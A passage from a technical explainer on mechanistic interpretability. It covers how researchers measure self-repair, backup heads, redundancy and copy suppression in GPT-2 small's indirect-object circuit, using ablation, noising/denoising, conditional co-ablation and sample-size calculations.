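Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, and the median error was at most 9% of the direction's range.

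However, the new doses lie between the old ones, so almost any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. The squared error was about a sixth of the line's for a parabola and about a quarter for straight segments joining neighbouring measurements. The responses therefore curve slightly even within the natural range, and most level off past full reversal.

### The same test on the IOI heads

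Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where the intervention can reach them. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes:

| Head | Role on IOI sentences | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
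| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Head 10.7, which suppresses names the model is already predicting, had by far the steepest slope. Two of the three exceptions, both backup heads, barely responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because head 10.7 was responding in between. The response became nearly straight when the researchers added head 10.7 to the core. The count of seven also depends on how the paper measured contributions. All ten heads had reliable slopes when it used the same method as in the true/false task.

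The paper concludes that self-repair releases an opposition already present in the intact model. I think the evidence supports this for head 10.7 and for the many neurons that lower the margin before any intervention. The evidence is weaker for the other heads, because a negative slope doesn't imply opposition. A head with an own value of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 would contribute nothing in the intact model, 0.1 at the midpoint and 0.2 after full reversal. It would fit the law perfectly, yet be an ordinary backup that takes over gradually. Head 10.0 counts as a counterweight even though it normally raises the right name's logit. The straight lines are evidence against a backup that stays idle until the signal falls below some threshold.

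The main experiments also cover only one task and one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions by their link to truth words, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. The fits use averages over hundreds of pairs, so they don't show that the law holds on each prompt, where Rushing and Nanda found the most noise. The paper doesn't calculate self-repair with Rushing and Nanda's formula either, so we don't know what share of it the counterweights supply. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component elsewhere could switch on only after an ablation.

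### Why the two estimates of rescaling differ

Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the response they measured. This is compatible with the earlier figure of about 30% because the two figures measure different effects of rescaling. Rushing and Nanda counted the amplification of the entire logit as repair, while Ahmad and colleagues asked how much rescaling could have changed the contribution of one later neuron. A scale factor of 1.02 raises a logit of 15 by 0.30 but changes a contribution of −1.42 by only −0.03. That change makes the contribution more negative, so it cannot explain a neuron that starts to help, and no positive scale factor can make a negative contribution positive.

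The interventions also differ. Ablating a head removes part of the residual stream and tends to shorten it, whereas a swap replaces a neuron's value with another that it naturally takes, or with a larger one at the stronger doses. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't carry over to deletion, where rescaling is real and needs a control. The check covered one neuron in each of three models, and the 4.5% came from a dose far outside the natural range. Within that range, the largest share was 0.6%. So rescaling probably doesn't explain the counterweights, but it can explain a good part of the self-repair in an ordinary ablation.

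### How to test a single component

1. Choose prompts on which the component has a clear direct effect, and set aside a second collection of a different kind. Decide whether to measure a single logit or a logit difference, because rescaling affects them differently.

2. Calculate the component's direct effect and that of its replacement, both with the scale from the intact run. The difference is ΔDE. With replacements from similar prompts, the new direct effect may be well above zero.

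3. Replace the component's output, let everything later respond, and record the total change. McGrath's group found large differences between individual replacements, so resample ablation needs many of them per prompt. Fifteen is a reasonable start.

4. Subtract ΔDE from the total change on each prompt, and plot the results before averaging. To report a percentage, divide the average repair by the average direct loss instead of averaging the ratios.

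5. Repeat the run with the final scale frozen at its original value. The difference between the two runs is the part due to rescaling. What remains is exactly the sum of the changes in later components' direct effects.

6. Look at what the components that changed were doing in the intact run. If they were lowering the answer, erasure has weakened. If they were contributing almost nothing, they are better candidates for backups.

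7. Try a half-strength replacement and a full swap with a matched prompt to see whether the response is gradual. Then repeat everything on the second collection.

The invented example below shows the accounting for one head, measured by logit difference:

| | Intact | Head replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head under test | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Later head that lowers the answer | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
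| Later head that was idle | 0.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| All other later components | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Letting the scale change | | | +0.1 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

Self-repair is −0.4 − (−1.1) = 0.7, so later changes offset 64% of the loss. More than half of the 0.7 comes from a head that now suppresses the answer less, and only 0.3 comes from anything like a backup.

The next table shows how to read other combinations:

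| ΔDE | Total change | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −2.0 | No net compensation, though repair and breakage may have cancelled out |
| −2.0 | −0.5 | Partial self-repair |
| −2.0 | 0 | Complete self-repair, or a later component that always cancelled this one |
| −2.0 | +0.4 | Overcorrection, or an artefact of the replacement (especially with zero ablation) |
| −2.0 | −3.5 | Later components depended on this one and now do worse |
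| 0 | −2.0 | The component works through later ones |
| +1.0 | +0.3 | The component lowers the answer, and later changes offset most of its removal |
| 0 | 0 | No visible role on these inputs, or an indirect role that other components can fill |

The measured repair is a net figure. If backups add 1.5 while other components contribute 1.0 less because they relied on the ablated head, the formula gives 0.5.

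The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret because the formula measures only the repair of direct effects. The heads that detect the repeated "John" have no direct effect on the answer, so if another head took over the detection, ΔDE and the total change would both be zero. In that case, the researcher can measure something closer to the detection itself, such as how strongly the name movers attend to "John". If that doesn't change either, the remaining option is to remove the head and its suspected substitutes together.

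## Finding redundant components by removing them together

A researcher has to find a component's substitutes before removing them along with it, and tests that alter one component at a time often miss them.

Suppose components A and B each output 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. In an OR gate, the final output is 1 if either component outputs 1. In an AND gate it is 1 only if both do, and in an additive gate it is half their sum. The table shows how far the output falls when we corrupt components in a clean run (noising), and how far it rises when we restore them in a corrupted run (denoising):

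| Gate | Fall from corrupting A | Fall from corrupting both | Interaction | Rise from restoring A | Rise from restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The interaction is the fall from removing both components together minus the sum of the falls from removing each alone. It is positive when the components can replace each other and negative when they depend on each other.

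### Which gates each method recovers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that, in automated circuit discovery, noising finds every input to AND and additive gates, while denoising finds every input to OR and additive gates.

Most discovery methods use noising, so they miss at least part of every OR gate. ACDC, for example, deletes whichever input to the gate it tests first and keeps the other. This is one reason repeated extractions can give different circuits. Methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact find neither input.

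Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of search and comparing the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find are additive. The two circuits need about the same number of edges, because if the noising circuit is much larger, some additive edges will appear only there and be mistaken for parts of AND gates.

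They tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for additive gates. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but that nearly follows from the definition, because an edge that mattered by itself would have been in the noising circuit. The inputs to OR gates nearly always came from components with the same function, which is better evidence because the definition doesn't require it.

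Removing the combined circuits from the model also did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size, so the combined circuits had captured more of what the model uses. But they weren't more faithful, and according to the paper, their practical advantage is hard to demonstrate so far.

The analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. Suppose instead that the output needs a third component C as well as either A or B. Corrupting A doesn't change the output because B still works, and restoring A in a corrupted run doesn't change it because C is still corrupted. Both single-component tests miss A, and only corrupting A and B together reveals them.

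### Overdetermined causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this blind spot to the theory of causation behind the tests. Ablating a component tests whether the output would have been different without it, which is similar to how the philosopher David Lewis defined causal dependence in 1973. But if two people each throw a stone hard enough to break a window, the breakage depends on neither stone. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. Lewis accepted that something can be a cause without the effect depending on it, whereas a typical circuit search treats a component as irrelevant if removing it changes nothing.

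Now suppose the second person throws only if the first misses. Philosophers call this preemption. The window still survives only if neither throws. Removing two components together can therefore show that they can replace each other, but not whether both were already working in the intact model.

Mueller also points out that A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. In a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, one feature that promoted the next number seemed to have no inputs. Mueller repeated the search, targeting that feature's activation instead of the model's prediction, and found earlier features that detect single numbers and increasing sequences. This can also help find redundant components early in a network, because later layers may compensate even when those components are removed together.

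### What noising and denoising measure

The gap between noising and denoising is itself a measure of how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write this as

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the noising result, which is how far the output falls when the component takes its corrupted value in a clean run. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the denoising result, which is how far the output rises when the component takes its clean value in a corrupted run. INT is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Four runs are enough to calculate it:

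$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{M\text{ restored}} - Y_{M\text{ corrupted}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $Y$ is the output and $M$ is the component. For A in the OR gate above, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, the opposite sign from the +1 in the table. Both numbers describe the same redundancy. INT asks how much more A matters when the rest of the model is clean, whereas the table's interaction asks how much more A matters once B is gone.

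The table below gives results for six heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 IOI prompts paired with prompts about unrelated names. Ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Noising effect (rank) | Denoising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +0.29 (12) | +2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 (142) | +1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.11 (20) | +0.48 (4) | −0.37 |
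| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +1.08 (2) | +0.02 (19) | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | +1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | +0.37 |

The name movers behave like inputs to an OR gate. Restoring head 9.9 alone brings back most of the behaviour, but removing it has only a small effect. The noising result for head 9.6 is misleading, because it ranks one of the circuit's main heads among the three most harmful in the model.

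Heads 5.5 and 8.6 show the opposite pattern. Restoring either one in a prompt with no repeated name has almost no effect, because the later steps lack the input they need. A researcher who ranked heads by their denoising effect to avoid interactions would therefore miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

However, a positive INT doesn't always mean an AND gate. Head 10.7 has a positive INT because it does harm in both runs, but less in the clean run.

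The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 across all 144 heads on this task, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On another task, where the model completes a range of years with a later year, the correlation was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

Groups of components can also interact so strongly that adding components to an ablation reduces the damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is present but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed. A joint test should therefore also report the effect of ablating each group by itself.

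### Prompts and test models that hide interactions

The choice of prompts can make these differences nearly disappear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, K$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between them. If the later computation is linear, $K$ is zero and so is the interaction. If both changes are half as large, the limit on INT is at most a quarter as large.

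In a subject–verb agreement test where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation between the noising and denoising rankings was 0.996. On the IOI task, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names instead of using unrelated ones.

The swap reduced what the test could reveal without making the model less redundant. Noising then left all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. Close agreement between the two methods may therefore mean only that the prompts differ too little to expose an interaction.

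Compiled test models have a similar problem. Researchers often check circuit-discovery methods on transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into model weights, because the correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr stores each variable in a subspace perpendicular to the others, so there is no superposition, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was essentially zero for every component and input pair. A discovery method can therefore do very well on these models without having to handle redundancy.

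### Conditional co-ablation

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues start from components that a researcher already knows about and look for others that matter more once those are gone. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and record the logits of the intact model, $z_0$.
2. Ablate each other head $u$ separately and record the logits, $z_u$.
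3. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the logits, $z_S$.
4. Ablate $S$ together with each head $u$ in turn and record the logits, $z_{S \cup u}$.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

The score in the last step is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ turns a list of logit changes $v$ into a single size. For each prompt it takes

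$$\sum_i p_i \, (v_i - \bar{v})^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, and $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is the average of this over prompts. Changes to likely tokens count for more, and raising every logit equally counts for nothing. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so it works without labels.

The score subtracts a head's effect in the intact model because a head can be important both before and after the removal without being a backup. A head whose effect stays the same scores zero.

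The paper proves that some backups are invisible in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. Two other components, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$, both have an activation of 1, and the output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

While $q$ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the value of $b$. Ablating $b$ or $n$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to each is zero. Once $q$ is 0, ablating $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating $n$ still does nothing. So no score based only on each component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish $b$ from $n$.

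Other tests on an intact model may still separate the two. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the end of an IOI sentence to the indirect object identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.96, but this method requires knowing what the backups do.

Before $\mathcal{E}$ measures its size, the change in $u$'s effect equals the sum of every interaction that involves $u$ and at least one member of $S$, including interactions among three or more components. For example, removing any one or two inputs of a three-input OR gate does nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. If $S$ contains two of the inputs, removing $S$ makes the third essential, and its score reveals it. The sum can still mislead, because positive and negative interactions may cancel.

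### Joint removals in the IOI circuit

The joint removals in GPT-2 small show how easy the redundancy is to miss. The intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57 on these prompts.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate falls | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, but neither group shows redundancy when removed alone. The joint effect of the three name movers is almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so a researcher who had removed only them could have concluded that they work independently and hardly matter. The redundancy is between the two groups, since removing both did 0.72 more damage than the sum of removing each one (an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72).

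With the name movers as the primary set, conditional co-ablation recovered the eight documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941. The best gradient-based score from the intact model reached 0.665, and scoring the heads after the removal without subtracting their effects in the intact model reached 0.758. Conditional co-ablation ranked only four of the eight backups in its top eight, although chance would put fewer than one there. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUROC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20.

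Rescaling doesn't explain these results. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation at its intact values, the AUROC rose to 0.983.

They also checked whether any disruption of similar size would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUROC averaged about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads one removes.

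The researcher therefore has to supply the primary set, and a bad choice gives a misleading ranking without warning. Leaving out correct heads does less harm than including unrelated ones. A single name mover as the primary set gave an AUROC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUROC to 0.74.

Several tests show that the selected heads matter, but not that they are the right backups. Adding the top eight to an incomplete IOI circuit made its response to losing the name movers more like the full model's. The gap between the two responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24, but was 0.50 when random heads were added instead. In another test, removing the name movers and the top eight gave logit differences that were 0.99 away, on average, from those after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The paper calls this a close match, although the distance was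 only a little larger, at 1.24, when random heads were removed instead of the top eight.

The evidence outside the IOI task is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by removing a primary set and then freezing each remaining head at its intact output. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the correlation between the scores and this measure was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads that conditional co-ablation selected did more damage than random heads when removed with the primary set. On average, they did 6.7 times as much damage as random heads, about the same as the 6.9 times for heads chosen by a gradient method that uses only the intact model.

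### What do the backup heads do?

Researchers describe the backup heads in three ways that seem to conflict. Wang's group and Gong's group describe heads that take over when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues describe a component that already works against the name movers' signal and opposes it less when the signal weakens. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers barely interact with them.

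The table below uses the third group's measurements to show how much removing each head lowers the logit difference, before and after the name movers are removed. A negative number means the model does better without the head.

| Head | Name movers present | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
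| 10.6 (resembles a name mover) | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| 10.1 (resembles a name mover) | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 (resembles a name mover) | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 (resembles a name mover) | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Each account fits some of these heads. Head 10.7 is the clearest case of opposition that ends, and its change is larger than the eight backups' changes combined. Head 10.2 looks like a recruit, since it contributes little before the removal and much more after it. Head 11.2 fits both accounts, because its contribution goes from harmful to helpful. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are removed.

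Some of the confusion comes from how Wang's group defined the backups. They chose heads whose direct effect was large enough after the name movers were removed, without requiring the effect to have grown. A head that always makes a modest contribution can therefore count as a backup. The name movers can't affect heads 9.0 and 9.7, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and none of the three name movers is in an earlier layer.

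The word "dormant" is also too strong for the group as a whole. In the measurements from Gong and colleagues, the eight backups already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the removal, an increase of 1.11. The contribution of the 133 heads outside both groups rose from −0.77 to +0.39, an increase of 1.16. So about half of the compensation came from heads that, as a group, had been lowering the logit difference. The paper doesn't break this figure down, but the 133 include the negative name movers.

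Differences in method probably explain much of the remaining disagreement:

- **Prompts.** Gong's group mainly used one template, while Vaidyanathan's used the original IOI dataset. This is unlikely to matter much, since Gong's group got AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93 on two other templates.
- **Ablation.** Gong's group set outputs to zero, and Vaidyanathan's replaced them with values from prompts about unrelated names. Gong's ranking held up under mean and resample ablation, with AUROCs of 0.96 or more. However, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that each head's interaction stays the same size.
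- **Measure.** Vaidyanathan's group averaged signed changes in the difference between two names, while the co-ablation score squares changes across the whole vocabulary. For every documented backup, less than 1% of the effect that Gong's group measured lay along the difference between the two names. A head that moves probability from "the" to both names would score well on one measure and show nothing on the other.

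Averaging can also hide backup behaviour that occurs only on some prompts. For head 10.10, the average interaction is close to zero, but the paper's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 across prompts. The head may take over on some sentences and do the reverse on others. Squaring the changes before averaging prevents them from cancelling.

Removing the signal gradually doesn't settle which account is right. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output grew by about 4 percentage points each time. Ahmad and colleagues also found gradual responses, but an ordinary backup could respond gradually too.

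The balance between these mechanisms also seems to vary between models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits the repair in Pythia and OPT models into the release of copy suppression (the kind of opposition that head 10.7 provides), responses from backup heads and MLPs, and normalisation. In OPT cases with the same initial loss of 0.5 logits, the share of the loss that remained after the release of copy suppression grew with model size. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the remaining loss was slightly larger than the initial 0.5 logits. So the importance of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models.

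### Choosing a method and a control

The cost of a joint-removal search depends mostly on what the researcher already knows. The table gives the number of runs over the prompt set for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, leaving out the unmodified runs:

| Method | Runs | What the researcher must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising and denoising each head | 288 | A clean and a corrupted prompt set | Redundant heads whose signal is useless unless something else is restored too |
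| Every pair of heads | 10,440 | Nothing more | Redundancy among three or more heads |
| Each candidate with each of 3 known heads | 567 | The known heads | Redundancy among three or more heads |
| Conditional co-ablation with 3 known heads | 283 | The known heads | Interactions that cancel, and backups for other heads |
| Removing two groups separately and together | 3 | Both groups | Which members of the groups matter |
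| Every combination of 11 heads | 2,047 | All 11 heads | Anything outside the 11 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, conditional co-ablation took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts. At the same speed, testing every pair would take about a day.

Pairwise tests are still useful for a small set of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used them on the early MLPs that GPT-2 small needs to complete a range of years. Performance fell by 0.37 when they removed MLP 1, by 0.52 when they removed MLP 2, and by 1.11 when they removed both. The last drop exceeds the sum of the first two by 0.22, and this positive interaction suggests that the two MLPs partly replace each other, which nobody had reported in the original circuit. MLP 0 had negative interactions with each of the next three MLPs, as expected in a chain where later MLPs use the output of earlier ones.

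Redundancy–synergy methods try to separate cases where components can replace each other from cases where they need each other. Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 decomposition of this kind by Aghilar and colleagues, which looks at how components depend on each other across different removals. Averaging over prompts can hide both cases. If A and B form an OR gate on half the prompts and an AND gate on the other half, removing one lowers the output by 0.5 on average and removing both lowers it by 1. An additive gate would give the same averages, even though the components' effects don't add on any of these prompts. Testing every combination of removals is the most thorough approach, but the number of runs doubles with each extra component, so it's practical only after a method that needs fewer runs has produced a short list.

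Every method needs a control that repeats the same measurements on random sets of components of the same size. Removing many components at once can push a model into states it never normally reaches, and the joint damage may then exceed the sum of the separate effects even without redundancy. In the IOI experiment, the effects of removing components in random sets were roughly additive, which makes the interaction between the name movers and their backups much more convincing.

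The random sets should come from the same layers as the suspected set and, if possible, do similar damage. Suppose a researcher draws 20 random sets and the suspected set has a larger interaction than all of them. If the suspected set were no different from the random ones, this would happen about once in 21 tries. That calculation holds only if the researcher chose the suspected set using different prompts from those in this test, because a search through thousands of combinations will always turn up some that look redundant on the prompts used for the search.

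## Varying the inputs and the removed components in one test

Redundancy can depend on the inputs, so a backup on one dataset may be the main contributor on another. If a researcher removes a component by itself on several kinds of text, but removes it together with its suspected substitutes on only one kind, they still don't know whether the substitutes can replace it on the others.

Two of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small play different roles on different inputs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used SAE features to identify two tasks for head 10.2, built a synthetic dataset for each, and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. On both datasets, ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss. Head 10.10 is also a backup on IOI sentences, but *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that it has an active role when a false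 statement in the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. On those prompts, head 10.10 strongly promotes the false answer alongside all three name movers, even with nothing removed. That result covers only what each head writes to the output, so we don't know whether these heads can replace each other on such prompts.

### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 was named a "negative name mover" because it lowers the logit of the right answer on IOI sentences. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's training data, and described its behavior more broadly. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.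 On IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it even though it is correct.

The group first examined the head's weights. When the head attends to a token, that same token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything except copy suppression:

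1. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and replaced the rest with averages.
2. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head is attending to.
3. They measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after this ablation, and compared it with the divergence after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect.

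The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

which came to 76.9%. Other choices gave very different figures:

| What the ablation keeps | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression, as above | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Copy suppression, as above | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression, as above | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
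| Attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

The second and third rows differ because the head harms almost as many completions as it helps, and these effects cancel in an average. The last two rows test whether the predicted token explains where the head attends. The main ablation tests this only partly, because it uses the head's actual attention and discards only the less expected tokens. McDougall and colleagues also applied the main ablation to other late heads, and many scored more than 50%. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but it is fairer to compare that score with those of the other heads than with zero.

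Copy suppression also explains why head 10.7 suppresses the correct name less once the name movers are removed. When the group ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later components. The backup heads instead attend more to the names once the name movers stop copying them.

### Later tests of the claim

The old label and the broader description predict different effects when the model has to recall a fact about a country. A head that works against right answers should lower the answer, whereas a copy-suppressing head should lower the country's name, which is in the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 mainly lower the country's name and don't appear to lower the answer directly. When a false statement competes with a known fact, these two heads account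 for 70% of the opposition to the false answer, so in that case they help the true answer.

The results of removing heads together also mostly fit the claim. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating head 8.6, which helps the name movers pick the right name, halves the harm that head 10.7 does on IOI sentences. But the simplest version of copy suppression doesn't explain why head 10.7 becomes slightly helpful once the name movers are removed. This may be because head 11.10 suppresses more when head 10.7 is missing, as McDougall's group had observed on OpenWebText.

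McDougall's group also speculated that such heads form to correct naive copying, and suggested looking at models partway through training. Dahiya and Blondin did this in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) with Pythia models, which prefer the repeated name on IOI prompts early in training. At step 2,000 in the 160M model, heads that copy the repeated name were already doing harm, while the head that later suppresses this name gave it less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, that share was 85%. This order fits the theory, but these tests of the suppressing head used only IOI prompts, so they don't show what it does on ordinary text.

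Heads with similar attention patterns can also have different effects. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a pattern like that of GPT-2's head 10.7 in small models, where the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head and so can't respond to its output. Suppression seems to make these models more confident, while head 10.7 makes GPT-2 less confident.

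### A worked audit

The invented numbers below illustrate a test that varies both the inputs and the removed components. The behaviour tested is recalling a name from earlier in the text, and the inputs are template sentences and natural passages that require it. Each number is the average fall in the log-probability of the correct token when components are removed, which can be measured without choosing a wrong answer for every natural passage.

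| Invented data | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Natural text | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Equal pool of the two | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.5 |

On templates, A and B can replace each other. On natural text, A does the job and B contributes nothing, perhaps because B responds to a phrase that only the templates contain. Each incomplete design would have led to a different conclusion:

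| Design | Likely conclusion | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single removals on templates | Neither component matters | Removing both costs 1.2 |
| Single and joint removals on templates | A and B back each other up | B can't replace A on natural text |
| Single removals on natural text, with or without the joint one | A does the work and B is idle | B can do A's job on templates |
| Single removals on both | A matters only on natural text | The templates need at least one of the two |
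| All removals on pooled inputs | A and B partly replace each other | They do so almost fully on one half and not at all on the other |

Running the two checks separately doesn't solve this. If the researcher tested single removals on both kinds of text but the joint removal only on templates, they would have to guess the joint removal's effect on natural text. Assuming the same interaction as on templates would give 0.9 + 0.0 + 1.0 = 1.9, but the actual effect is 0.9. If they tested the joint removal only on natural text, the same assumption would give 0.2 for templates instead of 1.2. This mistake could be serious for someone trying to disable a behaviour, because removing A would seem to work on natural text, but the behaviour would survive on inputs that resemble the templates.

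The pooled figure also depends on the mix of inputs. If 90% of them were natural text, the interaction would be 0.1, and a researcher might dismiss it as noise.

Both kinds of input need random control sets. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) restored five heads in Gemma 3 to their outputs on sentences without the negation, and measured how far the model's preference moved back. It moved 21.4% in the 12B model and 29.5% in the 4B model. Restoring random sets of heads moved it 2.1% in the 12B model and 12.0% in the 4B model, so the selected heads stand out more clearly from the controls in the 12B model, although their raw effect is smaller there.

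Testing on natural text can also show when a removal has broken the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated groups of heads associated with continuing repeated sequences. In one case, this removed 108.5% of the benefit the model gets from repetition, but it also raised the loss on natural text by 4.8 nats, which means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 120 (a geometric average). The result is therefore weak evidence about repetition in particular.

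### Calculating the interaction and choosing a sample size

Each prompt needs four runs: intact, without A, without B and without both. If $Y_i$ is the log-probability of the correct token on prompt $i$, the interaction on that prompt is

$$I_i = Y_i(\text{no A}) + Y_i(\text{no B}) - Y_i(\text{neither}) - Y_i(\text{intact})$$

For example, if the four values are −0.6, −0.5, −1.9 and −0.5, the interaction is 1.3. The estimate for a distribution is the average of $I_i$ over its $n$ prompts, with standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $I_i$. Subtracting within each prompt before averaging matters because the four runs share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard.

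To choose $n$, the researcher needs a rough value for $s$, preferably from a pilot. In Vaidyanathan's test of the IOI circuit against all the other heads, the 95% interval for the interaction was ±0.08 with 1,000 prompt pairs, which implies an $s$ of about 1.3 in logit difference. Pairs of single heads may vary less, so 1.3 is a cautious starting point. It gives these sample sizes:

| Aim | Independent prompts needed |
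|---|---|
| A 95% interval of ±0.2 | 163 |
| A 95% interval of ±0.1 | 650 |
| An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 | 332 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two distributions | 664 from each |

Suppose the invented audit used 400 independent prompts of each kind with this $s$. The average interaction would be 1.0 ± 0.13 on templates and 0.0 ± 0.13 on natural text, a difference of 1.0 ± 0.18. The natural-text result would support the claim that any interaction is smaller than about 0.13, but not that there is none. Pooling all 800 prompts would give 0.5 ± 0.1, the most precise of the three averages, but its interval would exclude the true value for each kind of text.

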